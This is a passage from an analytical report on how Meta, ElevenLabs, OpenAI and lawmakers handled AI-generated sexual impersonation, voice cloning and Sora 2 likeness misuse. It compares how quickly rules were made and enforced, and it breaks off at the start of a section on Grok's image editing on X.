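The Board found that the video met all three conditions. On consent, it held that AI-generated impersonation is "non-consensual by default", and it criticised Meta for inferring that the woman was not real only because she had not complained. She had closed her account, so she could not have used it to complain.

One reason for the Board's view is that a fake shows a scene somebody else invented. A leaked photograph is different because the person may have agreed to the picture and objected only to its publication, so reviewers need to find out what happened. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* makes a similar distinction, treating the fabrication of someone's likeness without permission as a harm separate from the sexual content.

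Meta's three conditions still fit leaked photographs better than fakes. Nobody produced the Instagram video in a private setting in the ordinary sense, but the scene looked private, and the Board accepted that as enough. In 2024 the rule required imagery to be non-commercial *or* produced in a private setting. It now requires both, even though the Board had asked Meta to waive the condition for AI-made content. The outdated part of the rule is its assumption about how intimate images are made, and replacing "photoshop" in a different standard did not change that.

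If "impersonation" means using a real person's likeness without permission, it is non-consensual by definition. The weak point in the Board's position is that a reviewer who sees an unfamiliar woman in a video still has to find out whether she is real. The Board suggested checking captions, comments and page titles for signs of impersonation. If there were none, and the poster had declared the use of AI, reviewers could conclude that the woman was invented. This test is narrower than the 2024 recommendation, which would have counted any sign of AI generation or manipulation as evidence of missing consent.

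A new signal might not have been enough in this case. The reports that reached Meta described the video as pornography, and the user stated in the appeal to the Board that it impersonated a particular woman. A better reporting form is therefore at least as important as a new signal, because it would let a user tell Meta about the impersonation, which the video itself can't show. The Board asked Meta to make AI sexual impersonation a separate category in its reporting forms worldwide. WITNESS went further and wanted a person to review every such report.

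Meta's formal reply in *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026) marks all three of the Board's recommendations as "assessing feasibility". That label is misleading for the consent signal, because Meta added that it did not believe the proposal was "operationally feasible". It argued that people may share AI images of themselves in an affirming way, and that removing those as intimate-image abuse would be disproportionate. But the Board had asked only about impersonations, and a woman who posts an AI picture of herself isn't impersonating anyone. Meta's argument would be a good objection to presuming that all AI-made sexual images lack consent. Its concern that reviewers can't always distinguish impersonations from images people make of themselves is stronger.

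Nudity is also a poor measure of the harm in some places. Experts told the Board that in certain conservative communities, a fake of a fully clothed woman with men can lead to forced marriage or violence. Its 2024 decision cites the reported killing of an 18-year-old in Pakistan by her father and uncle after an altered photograph of her with a man went viral. Meta's exploitation standard now bans the promotion of apps that make fake kissing pictures, but its conditions for removing an intimate image still depend on nudity, sexual activity or a suggestive pose, so a fake kiss posted by a stranger might not meet them.

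### Who may report on a victim's behalf

Meta could have learned from the woman's friend that she was real, but it does not ordinarily count such reports as evidence. It told the Board that it can't reliably check whether someone who claims to speak for the person in an image has her permission. An ex-partner or a hostile stranger could make false claims about pictures that consenting adults had shared, and Meta would remove the pictures. The company makes an exception for police, the media and the outside organisations it trusts. A first-time victim is unlikely to have contacts at any of these.

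The Board proposed "connected accounts", which would let a user name trusted friends or relatives in advance so that Meta would accept their reports of intimate imagery on her behalf. Because she would choose them from her own account, Meta would not have to check later that they had her permission.

In its reply, Meta repeated that verifying a reporter's authority at scale was the "primary challenge". This objection is weaker for connected accounts than for reports from strangers, because a woman authorises a friend by naming them. Meta would still need to confirm that the woman who named the friend is the woman in the image, but it has much the same problem when a woman reports a fake of herself. Its bullying standard already lets an "authorized representative" confirm that certain content is unwanted, though only where reviewers have additional context.

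A larger gap in the proposal is that few people would name a contact before they needed one. The woman in the video had closed her account, so she might have had nobody connected to it. Some Board members therefore wanted Meta to also accept reports from account holders who recognise someone without an account. That would have helped her, but it brings back the verification problem in full. The Board also considered opt-in face matching but rejected it because of the risks of surveillance and bias.

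Meta pointed to StopNCII.org, a service it supported. Adults can use it to create a fingerprint of an intimate image, real or AI-made, which participating platforms use to find matches. People keep control of the picture and do not have to report each copy. But a woman must have the fake image before she can create its fingerprint, and she has to repeat the process for each new fake.

### Legal deadlines and Board recommendations

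Legislators have set time limits for removing such images. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act became law on 19 May 2025 and gave platforms one year to set up a removal process. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to take down a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. This includes deepfakes and copies of the image, according to the official advice in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). The Oversight Board gives India's limit as 24 hours after a complaint and the UK's as 48 hours. The EU has agreed to ban AI tools that make such images.

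The American law also handles consent differently from Meta. Playboy's notice to users, *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, for example, calls for a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a good-faith statement that it was published without consent. An authorised representative may send the request. The person making the claim takes responsibility for it, so the platform doesn't have to infer consent from captions or press reports.

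The Act requires the image to be removed within 48 hours. In 2024, Meta's system could close an unread report after 48 hours, unless its software flagged a likely violation or the report concerned child sexual abuse.

The Federal Trade Commission enforces the duty. By 20 May 2026, a day after the duty took effect, the agency had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), asking the public to report platforms that missed the deadline. Warnings and complaints put some pressure on platforms, but they don't show how often platforms comply.

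The law and the Board's recommendations have produced different kinds of change:

| Change | Who asked, and when | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "photoshop" | Oversight Board, July 2024 | Meta agreed in September 2024 and made the change after June 2026 | Nearly two years or more |
| Replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual" | Oversight Board, July 2024 | Meta does not expect to do it | None |
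| Treat AI manipulation as evidence of missing consent | Oversight Board, July 2024; narrower version, June 2026 | Meta named AI imagery in the rule in October 2025 but added no signal | 15 months for the partial change |
| Remove reported images within 48 hours | US Congress, May 2025 | Binding on platforms from May 2026 | 12 months |

The legal deadline was therefore faster, and Meta could not keep it under assessment. It changed how quickly a platform must respond, but there is little sign that it changed what Meta's public rules forbid. Meta presented the October 2025 revision as part of its answer to the Board. The revision came five months after the Act became law, so the legislation may have helped prompt it, but the timing alone doesn't show whether it did.

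Law probably had more influence on reporting. In June 2026 Meta's specialised form for intimate images, which lists deepfakes as a reason for reporting, was open only to residents of Texas and Florida, but Meta was extending it to the rest of the United States. The restriction to two states suggests that state law prompted the form, and the extension fits the new federal duty. The Board had asked for something similar worldwide, and Meta was still assessing that in September.

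Deadlines can also lead to the over-removal that Meta fears from third-party reports. A platform that risks a penalty for leaving up an illegal image, but none for removing a lawful one, has reason to remove whatever people report, and people can easily claim falsely to be reporting in good faith. The American duty covers only images that expose particular parts of the body or show sexual conduct, so it would probably not cover the Instagram video, in which the woman is clothed.

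Her location may have ruled it out anyway. The Board lists the case under Colombia, Mexico and Peru. Colombia and Peru treat using a deepfake as an aggravating factor in a crime, which may increase the punishment of whoever made the video but sets no deadline for platforms. The Board ordered Meta to remove this one about nine months after it was posted, and Meta gave itself seven days to comply.

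## Voice cloning: ElevenLabs released first, OpenAI held back

The developer of a voice-cloning tool, unlike a platform, decides who can make a fake. The tool uses a short recording of someone talking to read any text aloud in that person's voice. OpenAI and ElevenLabs, a start-up, both had the technology by early 2023. ElevenLabs opened its tool to the public and added safeguards after people misused it, while OpenAI limited access and set conditions first.

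Both companies must have known the danger was not new. In 2019 a manager at a British energy company wired more than $240,000 abroad after a caller using a clone of his boss's voice told him to. In 2020 a Hong Kong bank manager authorised $35 million in transfers after a similar call from a supposed client. Senator Maggie Hassan recounts both frauds in letters to voice-cloning companies, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress.

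### ElevenLabs' first nine days

ElevenLabs announced $2 million in funding and a public beta of its speech software on 23 January 2023, according to Futurism's *Series of Un4Chanate Events*. Six days later, users of the anonymous message board 4chan posted clips of celebrity voices making racist and other abusive remarks. Vice found that they appeared to have used ElevenLabs to imitate the actor Emma Watson and the podcasters Joe Rogan and Ben Shapiro. In one clip, Watson's voice read from *Mein Kampf*, according to a *Times* report in the AI Incident Database.

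The next day, a Monday, ElevenLabs acknowledged "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases" but said most people used the tool well. The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023) lists the safeguards ElevenLabs had announced by Wednesday. Free users would no longer be able to create custom voices, and the company would launch a tool to detect AI-generated audio and ban accounts that others reported for harmful content.

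ElevenLabs added safeguards three days after the first documented misuse, which is very fast compared with Meta. But none of the three measures checked whether the person whose voice was cloned had agreed to it. Charging for the feature deters casual pranksters and leaves a payment record. A ban comes after the clip is out, and a detection tool helps only listeners who already suspect a clip is fake.

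The company also had early notice of whose voices people would want to fake. In February 2023, a doctored news video made Joe Biden appear to attack transgender people, when he had really been talking about tanks. Lajka (2023) reported in *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* that the video had hundreds of thousands of views within a week.

### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, a calling firm placed 9,581 automated calls to likely Democratic voters. A voice like Biden's told them to save their vote for November. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the US communications regulator, describes how the calls were made. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, emailed a script to an acquaintance at 8:57 the previous morning, and at 10:13 the acquaintance sent back two versions of the recording, made with ElevenLabs' software.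 Kramer's father paid $150 for the work. Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls* identifies the acquaintance as Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, who said the job took about 20 minutes.

Kramer also made the calls appear to come from the number of a former state party chair who was running a write-in campaign for Biden. According to Perkins Coie (2024), a law firm, he admitted devising the scheme without telling his client Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden for the nomination.

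An industry group that traces illegal robocalls identified Lingo Telecom as the company that had put many of the calls on the network. Lingo named its customer, Life Corp., which named Voice Broadcasting, a related firm that Kramer had hired. Meanwhile, Pindrop, a voice-security company, analysed the recording and concluded that ElevenLabs' software had generated it. Carpenter then told NBC News that Kramer had paid him to make the recording.

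ElevenLabs suspended the account behind the recording, the kind of penalty it had promised a year earlier, but thousands of voters had already received the call. A block on cloning the president's voice could have stopped the recording from being made with ElevenLabs, though Kramer might have found another tool.

American regulators responded quickly, but their measures applied to callers and telephone companies. On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the calls, the FCC confirmed that existing limits on calls using an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI voices. It proposed a $6 million fine for Kramer in May and imposed it in September, after he did not respond substantively. The fine was for falsifying the caller's number, an offence that does not depend on what the call says. The FCC also penalised the telecom company that transmitted the calls. New Hampshire's attorney general charged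 Kramer with crimes, and a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

None of this required ElevenLabs to change its product. The Federal Trade Commission had started writing a rule against impersonating individuals, which might have affected toolmakers, but the work stalled. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* describes a petition asking the agency to resume the rulemaking and investigate companies whose tools facilitate voice-cloning scams.

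### OpenAI's preview

OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* introduced Voice Engine to the public on 29 March 2024. The model could imitate a speaker from a single 15-second sample. OpenAI had developed it in late 2022 and already used it for ChatGPT's preset voices. A small group of partners had been testing it privately since late 2023.

The partners had found uses for it. Age of Learning, an education company, used a wider range of voices in its reading material for children. HeyGen translated videos while keeping the original speaker's voice, and Dimagi gave community health workers spoken feedback in languages such as Swahili. Livox offered natural-sounding voices to people who can't speak. At a Rhode Island health system, doctors restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using the soundtrack of a video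 she had made for a school project.

OpenAI's terms banned these partners from impersonating anyone without consent or legal right. They needed the speaker's explicit, informed consent and had to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They could not build products that let individual users create their own clones. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored how the partners used the model.

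OpenAI believed that any wide release should also include a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. It urged banks to stop using a customer's voice as proof of identity, which would reduce the harm from any company's cloning tool.

OpenAI has since widened access to voice cloning but has not opened it to everyone. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to a product called Custom Voices, still only for eligible customers. The restriction remained in October 2026. OpenAI's documentation no longer uses the name Voice Engine, so it is unclear whether Custom Voices uses the same model.

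To clone a voice, a customer must now supply two recordings. One is of the speaker reading a fixed sentence, in one of 16 languages, consenting to the use of their voice. The other is the sample to copy, and the voices must match. This meets OpenAI's first condition from 2024. It also makes a blocklist less important for cloning, since a politician would have to read the sentence aloud before anyone could copy their voice.

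The consent check could exclude people who have lost fluent speech, because they may be unable to read out the required sentence even if they want their old voice back. Unless OpenAI makes exceptions, the patient in Rhode Island, OpenAI's own example, might not qualify under the present rules.

### What testers could clone elsewhere

While OpenAI held back, researchers tested rival tools. In May 2024, four months after the Biden call, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, reported that popular tools had produced convincing clones of well-known politicians in 193 of 240 attempts, or about 80%. The following month, Proof News examined eight services in *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent* and found that most made little or no attempt to confirm that the speaker had agreed.

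Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published a study in March 2025 of six companies whose voice-cloning tools were free or cheap and whose precautions varied. Its researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available audio, as a scammer might with a social media video. Brookman (2025) described the results to a Senate subcommittee in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. Consumer Reports counted a measure as a safeguard against unauthorised cloning only if it used technical means to confirm the speaker's consent or limit users to cloning their own voices, so a box to tick did not qualify.

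The researchers easily made a clone with four of the six products. They also recorded what information each company asked for when a customer opened an account, since that affects whether anyone can trace a fraudulent recording.

| Company | Check on the speaker's consent | Needed to open an account |
|---|---|---|
| Resemble AI | Spoken phrase | More than a name and email address |
| Descript | Spoken phrase | Name, email address or both |
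| ElevenLabs | User's own statement | More than a name and email address |
| Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify | User's own statement | Name, email address or both |

Two years after the 4chan clips, ElevenLabs could identify its customers better than most rivals could, but it still took their word that they had consent to clone a voice. The study did not measure what companies do after someone makes a clone, such as monitoring or banning accounts, so it may understate ElevenLabs' overall protection. However, a ban comes too late for a relative who has already heard a cloned voice begging for bail money.

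In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) asked federal and state authorities to act against Speechify, which began as a reading aid for people with dyslexia. Law students had used its tool to clone the voices of a private person and of a public figure who had not licensed their voice, and had made synthetic voices read messages typical of known scams. They also made a Biden clone repeat the New Hampshire message word for word. By then Speechify was prompting users to read a script, but the complaint alleges that this gave no meaningful protection. The complaint was written by an advocacy group to persuade regulators and covers only one company, but the Biden recording shows that a commercial tool could still produce the 2024 fake.

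### The rules in 2026

ElevenLabs now prohibits scams, cloning a voice without consent and cloning a child's voice. Its "no-go voices" policy is meant to detect and block attempts to clone particular public figures. These rules cover the misuse of 2023 and 2024 well, but how well the company enforces them is much less clear. In April 2026 Hassan asked the company how many users it had banned for scams, how many people had tried to clone a blocked voice, and what share of those attempts it had stopped in real time. She also asked whether the public could use a tool, promised in 2023, to recognise ElevenLabs' audio. She sent similar letters to Lovo, Speechify and VEED. Congress was considering new laws against scams at the time, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026).

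Consent rules also don't cover voices that don't belong to a real person. A scammer claiming to call from a bank or courting someone on a dating app only needs a plausible voice. Hassan pointed out that ElevenLabs advertised hundreds of "flirty" voices, and that romance scams cost Americans more than $1 billion a year.

Any customer of OpenAI's programming interface can now create a new voice from a written description, with no recording and no consent. OpenAI forbids requests to imitate a named person or to make a child's voice, and it requires customers to tell listeners that the speech is AI-generated. These voices are less useful for impersonating a grandson, but a caller posing as a tax official could use one. To prevent such misuse, OpenAI depends on its usage policies and whatever monitoring it does, much as ElevenLabs does.

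### The four dates

| | ElevenLabs | OpenAI, cloning from a recording |
|---|---|---|
| Public release of the capability | 23 January 2023 | No general release by October 2026; private tests from late 2023 |
| First documented misuse | 29 January 2023 | No publicly known case |
| Rule that covers it | First safeguards by 1 February 2023; blocked voices by April 2026 at the latest | Partner terms by March 2024 |
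| Working enforcement | No technical consent check in March 2025; success of the blocked-voices policy unknown | Consent recording required by October 2026; not among the products Consumer Reports tested |

ElevenLabs added its first safeguards three days after the misuse, but the Biden call came 357 days after the 4chan clips, and the consent problem was still there 14 months after that. OpenAI had no such lag because it set its rules before general access. Its empty row for misuse is weaker evidence that this approach works than it looks, because a few vetted partners have little reason to break the rules, and outsiders have few chances to catch them if they do.

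### Whether holding back did any good

OpenAI's caution probably prevented some misuse of its own model, because its brand and huge user base would have made a free cloning tool attractive to the people who flocked to ElevenLabs' beta. The argument that it reduced the total number of voice scams is much weaker, since anyone OpenAI turned away could go to one of the companies in the Consumer Reports study. The FBI counted more than $893 million in reported losses to AI-related scams in 2025, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026). That figure covers every kind of AI, not just voice cloning, but it is not evidence that one developer's restraint kept the technology from criminals.

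Critics of holding back can add that a hospital or small charity outside OpenAI's group of partners could not use Voice Engine in 2024, whatever its purpose. But if rival tools were good enough for scammers, they were presumably good enough for many hospitals and charities too, so competition reduces the harm of OpenAI's delay as well as its benefit. The remaining harm falls mainly on people whose needs the rivals met badly, perhaps in less common languages. Many of the other uses that OpenAI described, such as reading to children, need a pleasant voice but not a particular person's, so preset voices could serve them.

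ElevenLabs' defenders argue more convincingly that a company that tests only with vetted partners may miss what hostile users, such as those on 4chan, will try. OpenAI wrote its conditions two months after the Biden call, so some of its apparent foresight may have come from watching what happened to ElevenLabs. Yet the public release taught ElevenLabs little that it could not have guessed, since criminals had used cloned voices for years and celebrity face-swaps dated from 2017.

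Descript and Resemble AI sold cloning tools to the public but made customers speak a set phrase first as a consent check. ElevenLabs could also have released early with such a check, by offering ready-made voices to everyone in its beta and requiring a phrase only for clones. That would have served most narrators and publishers from the first day. It would have lost some customers with good reasons to clone a voice whose owner couldn't record the phrase, though staff could have reviewed those requests individually. This would have been a heavier burden for a start-up with $2 million than for OpenAI, which had other products to sell while it waited.

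## Sora 2: three weeks of rule changes after release

OpenAI restricted voice cloning to approved customers, but on 30 September 2025 it launched Sora 2, a model that turns a written prompt into a short, realistic video with sound, along with an app for sharing the results. The company knew that the main danger was misuse of people's likenesses. The *Sora System Card* for the previous model had already listed it, and the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), published on launch day, lists "nonconsensual use of likeness" among the new risks. OpenAI chose a rule that fitted the risk for living people, but it allowed videos of dead people and copyrighted characters and dealt with objections afterwards.

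### The rules on release day

OpenAI blocked videos of real people who had not agreed to appear through a feature called a cameo. To make a cameo, users recorded themselves speaking and filmed themselves from several angles, then chose who else could put them in videos. Users could not upload footage or photographs that showed a realistic person. At first, they also needed an invitation to join.

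Before the launch, OpenAI had outside testers try to get round these protections. It also gave thousands of prompts designed to produce unsafe output to a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, then measured how much of the unsafe output its filters caught. The filters caught 98.4% of nude or sexual content that used a real person's likeness, and between 95.1% and 99.7% of unsafe output in five other categories. OpenAI published no score for harmless-looking videos of people who had not consented, although its consent rule forbade those too.

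Copyrighted characters had the opposite default. In the week before the release, OpenAI began telling film studios and talent agencies that their material could appear unless they objected, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out* (2025). It refused blanket objections covering everything a studio or artist owned (Jackson, *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*, 2025). Owners had to fill in a form to block particular characters or flag particular videos, according to a Harvard law journal's note, *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025).

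Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company's general approach was to treat likeness and copyright "distinctly", according to Music Business Worldwide. The distinction is familiar in law but hard to maintain in a video generator. A film character usually has an actor's face, so a user who asks for the character may also get the actor's likeness.

OpenAI's public wording about dead people was misleading. *Launching Sora responsibly* (OpenAI, 2025) promised measures to "block depictions of public figures", and the system card promised to block depictions of real people who had not consented. Read literally, both promises covered Martin Luther King Jr. But according to Android Authority, a spokesperson confirmed to PCMag that OpenAI allowed videos of historical figures.

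| Who or what the video showed | Default on 30 September | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| A living person | Blocked | The person records a cameo and shares it |
| A copyrighted character | Allowed | The owner asks OpenAI to block that character |
| A dead public figure | Allowed | OpenAI had announced no procedure |

### Characters: the promise of 3 October

Users quickly made videos of famous cartoon characters behaving badly. One showed SpongeBob SquarePants giving a speech as a dictator, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*, and another showed him cooking illegal drugs. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big Hollywood studios, complained that infringing videos had "proliferated" on Sora and across social media. Talent agencies told the *Hollywood Reporter* that OpenAI had misled them before the launch by telling some rights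 holders that they would have to opt out and others the opposite, according to Futurism's *Opting In to Opt Out*.

On 3 October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in *Sora update #1* to give rights holders "more granular control". This would be similar to the opt-in rule for living people, and would include the option of keeping a character out of Sora altogether. He also planned to share revenue with owners who let users generate their characters.

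Altman's post gave no date beyond "soon" and did not explain how someone would prove they owned a character. He expected the payment scheme to take trial and error and warned that some videos would get through that shouldn't. By 20 October OpenAI had promised to block well-known characters from the app's public feed and take down existing videos that broke its policy, according to MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025). The block would probably cover a studio's mascot but might not cover an independent illustrator's character.

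### The dead: 8 to 16 October

On 7 October Zelda Williams, whose father Robin Williams died in 2014, asked people on Instagram to stop sending her AI videos of him. Kelly Carlin-McCall, daughter of the comedian George Carlin, said she received daily emails about AI videos of her father. The next day an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask the company not to use the figures' likenesses. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025) notes that OpenAI did not clarify what counted as recent. Carlin died in 2008 and Martin Luther King Jr. in 1968. In California, heirs own the rights to a public figure's likeness for 70 years after death, so a narrow reading of "recently" would have given families less protection than state law did.

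Users had made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, fleeing from police and making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech. His daughter Bernice King had publicly supported Williams's request and added, "Please stop." Late on 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate jointly announced that the company had paused videos of him while it strengthened its protections for historical figures. Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) describes OpenAI's approach to safeguards as "shoot-first, aim-later".

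The statement also widened the rule, dropping the word "recently". OpenAI acknowledged "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but now said that public figures and their families should have the final say. Any estate or authorised representative could ask OpenAI to exclude a likeness.

OpenAI's wording implied that it might eventually allow videos of King again, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* (2025), but the company set no date or conditions. It also did not explain what proof a representative needed or how quickly it would act. Its offer to keep a likeness out of "Sora cameos" used an odd term, since a cameo starts with a recording that users make of themselves, and King never made one.

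After OpenAI paused videos of King, users could still generate videos of other dead people unless someone asked the company to block them. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma*, a post from a University of North Carolina law journal, notes that these included famous historical figures. The post also explains that the First Amendment restricts the American government, not private companies, so OpenAI could block King without breaching it. The company's free-speech argument was therefore about what it thought people should be able to make.

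### Bryan Cranston: 20 October

When Sora 2 launched, users could generate the face and voice of the *Breaking Bad* actor Bryan Cranston, who is alive and had not opted in. He told his union, SAG-AFTRA, and his agents. On 20 October, OpenAI, Cranston, the union, United Talent Agency, Creative Artists Agency and an association of talent agents issued a joint statement (SAG-AFTRA, 2025).

OpenAI expressed regret for the "unintentional generations", said it had strengthened its safeguards and promised to respond "expeditiously" to complaints. But the statement included no deadline for answering a complaint, no description of the new safeguards and no figures to show whether they worked. All the parties endorsed the NO FAKES Act, a proposed federal law against unauthorised digital replicas.

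The rule for living people did not change, because it had covered Cranston from the first day. OpenAI's filters had failed to enforce it. The King videos were a different kind of failure, since the filters let them through as OpenAI intended. The dates also differ for each group:

| | Living people | Copyrighted characters | Dead public figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release of the capability | 30 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 |
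| First documented misuse | Soon after release (Cranston) | By 3 October | By 7 October |
| Rule that covers it | 30 September | Promised on 3 October | 8 October for the "recently deceased", 16 October for other estates |
| Working enforcement | Unknown, though OpenAI had tightened its filters by 20 October | Unknown | King blocked by 16 October, others only on request |

### What an ordinary person could do

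OpenAI's October changes were most useful to people who had someone to act for them. The company had told studios and agencies about its copyright plans before the launch, and the agency WME opted all its clients out. A family needed an estate or an authorised representative to keep a dead relative out of Sora. Cranston had a union that could negotiate with OpenAI and agents who could sign a joint statement.

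Organised complainants could threaten lawsuits, lobby for legislation and attract the press. They could also search for violations, though this was too much work for many of them. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA told NPR that rights holders could not feasibly find every use of their material. A critic quoted by The Public's Radio objected to letting things continue "unless and until someone complains".

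Ordinary living people had good protection by default. The rules barred videos of anyone who had not made a cameo, and the ban on uploading photographs of people kept strangers from supplying someone else's face. The model was also much less likely to have learned a private person's face than Cranston's.

Someone who did make a cameo could limit who used it, withdraw permission at any time, and see every video that included them, even other users' unpublished drafts. They could delete or report those videos and block the accounts that made them. Creative Bloq (2025) reported that from 5 October they could also give instructions restricting how others used their cameo, but that users were already finding ways round the new controls.

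These tools worked only inside Sora. Deleting a video there did not remove copies posted on other platforms, which applied their own rules and labels. It was also hard to specify in advance which uses of a likeness to forbid. Willison, the software developer, relayed the account of someone who traced a video to a profile containing only fetish clips of women with large, pregnant bellies. Willison doubted that any classifier could recognise every fetish, and warned people to consider this before letting strangers use their likeness.

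OpenAI later relaxed the rule on uploads. According to its *Creating with Sora safely*, users could make videos from photographs of family and friends if they attested that the people shown had consented. Digital Watch Observatory's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* (2026) dates the note to 23 March 2026. OpenAI filtered these videos more strictly than cameos and always watermarked them. But it now took the uploader's word for someone else's consent, much as ElevenLabs did with voices, and the people shown did not have the control that a cameo gave.

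### Why the app closed

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down, citing demand for computing power. In a statement quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a spokesperson said that "as we focus and compute demand grows", the Sora team would work on simulating the physical world to advance robotics. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using significant computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI wanted to use the capacity for coding tools and business customers.

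Money was probably also a reason for the closure. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, attributes it to a shift towards more profitable investments. Three days after the launch, Altman had written that people were generating far more videos than expected, often for tiny audiences, and that OpenAI would "have to somehow make money".

MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) does link the closure to the deepfakes, arguing that restrictions on depicting celebrities reduced interest in an app that had briefly been the most popular free one in Apple's store. This is plausible, and it would make the October complaints an indirect cause of the closure. But interest in novelty apps often fades anyway, and MacRumors offers no evidence to separate that effect from the effect of the restrictions.

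Nothing suggests that OpenAI closed Sora because of deepfakes. In November 2025 the consumer group Public Citizen demanded that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2, calling the release part of a "consistent and dangerous pattern" (Fortune, 2025), but OpenAI kept the app running for more than five months after that. On 12 March 2026 it expanded the Sora API, the interface through which other companies' software used the model, to allow longer and sharper videos, and a week later it added an editor to the app, according to TechInformed. OpenAI would have been unlikely to expand Sora if it was about to close it for safety reasons.

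The API's timetable also fits a commercial decision. OpenAI commits in *Deprecations* to giving at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. It gave the full six months for Sora 2.

OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. On 24 September, it planned to shut down the API and every version of the Sora 2 model on it, and it named no replacement. It also planned to delete users' data permanently after any final period for exporting videos.

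The model itself may return. In October 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI was in talks with a start-up founded by the former Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former Sora leader Bill Peebles and the former Dropbox finance chief Sujay Jaswa. The start-up would adapt Sora for film-makers and give OpenAI a stake, according to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026). The parties had not decided whether the start-up would get the model's weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. With them, it could run Sora on its own computers, and its own filters would then control whether users could generate videos of Cranston or King.

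Sam Gregory of WITNESS argued that closing Sora fixed little, because the app had already accustomed people to doubting what they saw, whether it was comedy or footage of the war in Iran. He said those consequences would "reverberate even if the app is gone".

### Whether to make rules in public

Altman defended the October changes as the result of what OpenAI learned after launch. He wrote that the company had discussed the issues at length beforehand, but that with a product in use it could "do more than just theorize". According to *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama*, he told reporters that people had reacted to the product differently than the company had expected. Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?* argues that the earlier platforms that survived also began in chaos and developed systems for regulating copyrighted material and rewarding creators.

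OpenAI acted quickly. It promised a change for characters 3 days after release, offered families a procedure after 8 and blocked videos of King after 16, whereas Meta took nearly two years to replace the word "photoshop". Some of what OpenAI learned would also have been hard to predict. For example, people wanted to open their cameos to everyone and still control how others used them, and OpenAI responded within a week.

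The argument is much weaker for the complaints that caused most of the trouble. OpenAI told studios in the week before the launch that they would have to opt out, so it had a chance to hear their objections. Creative industries had already opposed opt-out rules for training AI models. People had also been making degrading deepfakes of celebrities since 2017, and it was easy to foresee that some users would depict dead people if living people were off limits.

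The comparison with earlier platforms also has a weakness. Those platforms could act only on videos people had already made, while OpenAI, like Meta with its image generator, could refuse a request. OpenAI could also study how the older platforms had eventually solved the problem.

OpenAI released the app by invitation, but people downloaded it more than a million times in about ten days, and clips of Martin Luther King Jr. spread across social media. Working out the rules after release might have been safer if the group of users had stayed small. OpenAI also opened the API on 6 October, three days after Altman had told rights holders to expect a "very high rate of change".

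A stricter default would have limited legitimate satire, teaching and criticism involving historical figures, and a family's veto can protect a reputation that deserves scrutiny. Consequence's *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures* raises a related worry, that AI companies under political pressure might soon refuse to mock one party or to depict real people at all. A company that makes its rules in response to complaints is especially at risk of this, because powerful people's complaints are effective.

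But OpenAI gave families the veto anyway, so its permissive start protected satire of King for only sixteen days. It could have blocked named dead people at launch and learned much of what users wanted from the refused requests before deciding which uses to allow. OpenAI could have lifted an overly strict block the next day, with some jokes and lessons lost in the meantime, but it could not recall the videos of King that people had already downloaded.

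## Grok's image editing on X

In December 2025, three months after OpenAI launched Sora 2, X gave every account holder a tool for altering other people's photographs. The tool ran on Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which also owns X. Grok's account posted the altered pictures on X, so the same corporate group built the model, released its output and moderated the site. The group's written rules already banned the worst of those pictures.

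### What the rules said before the tool existed

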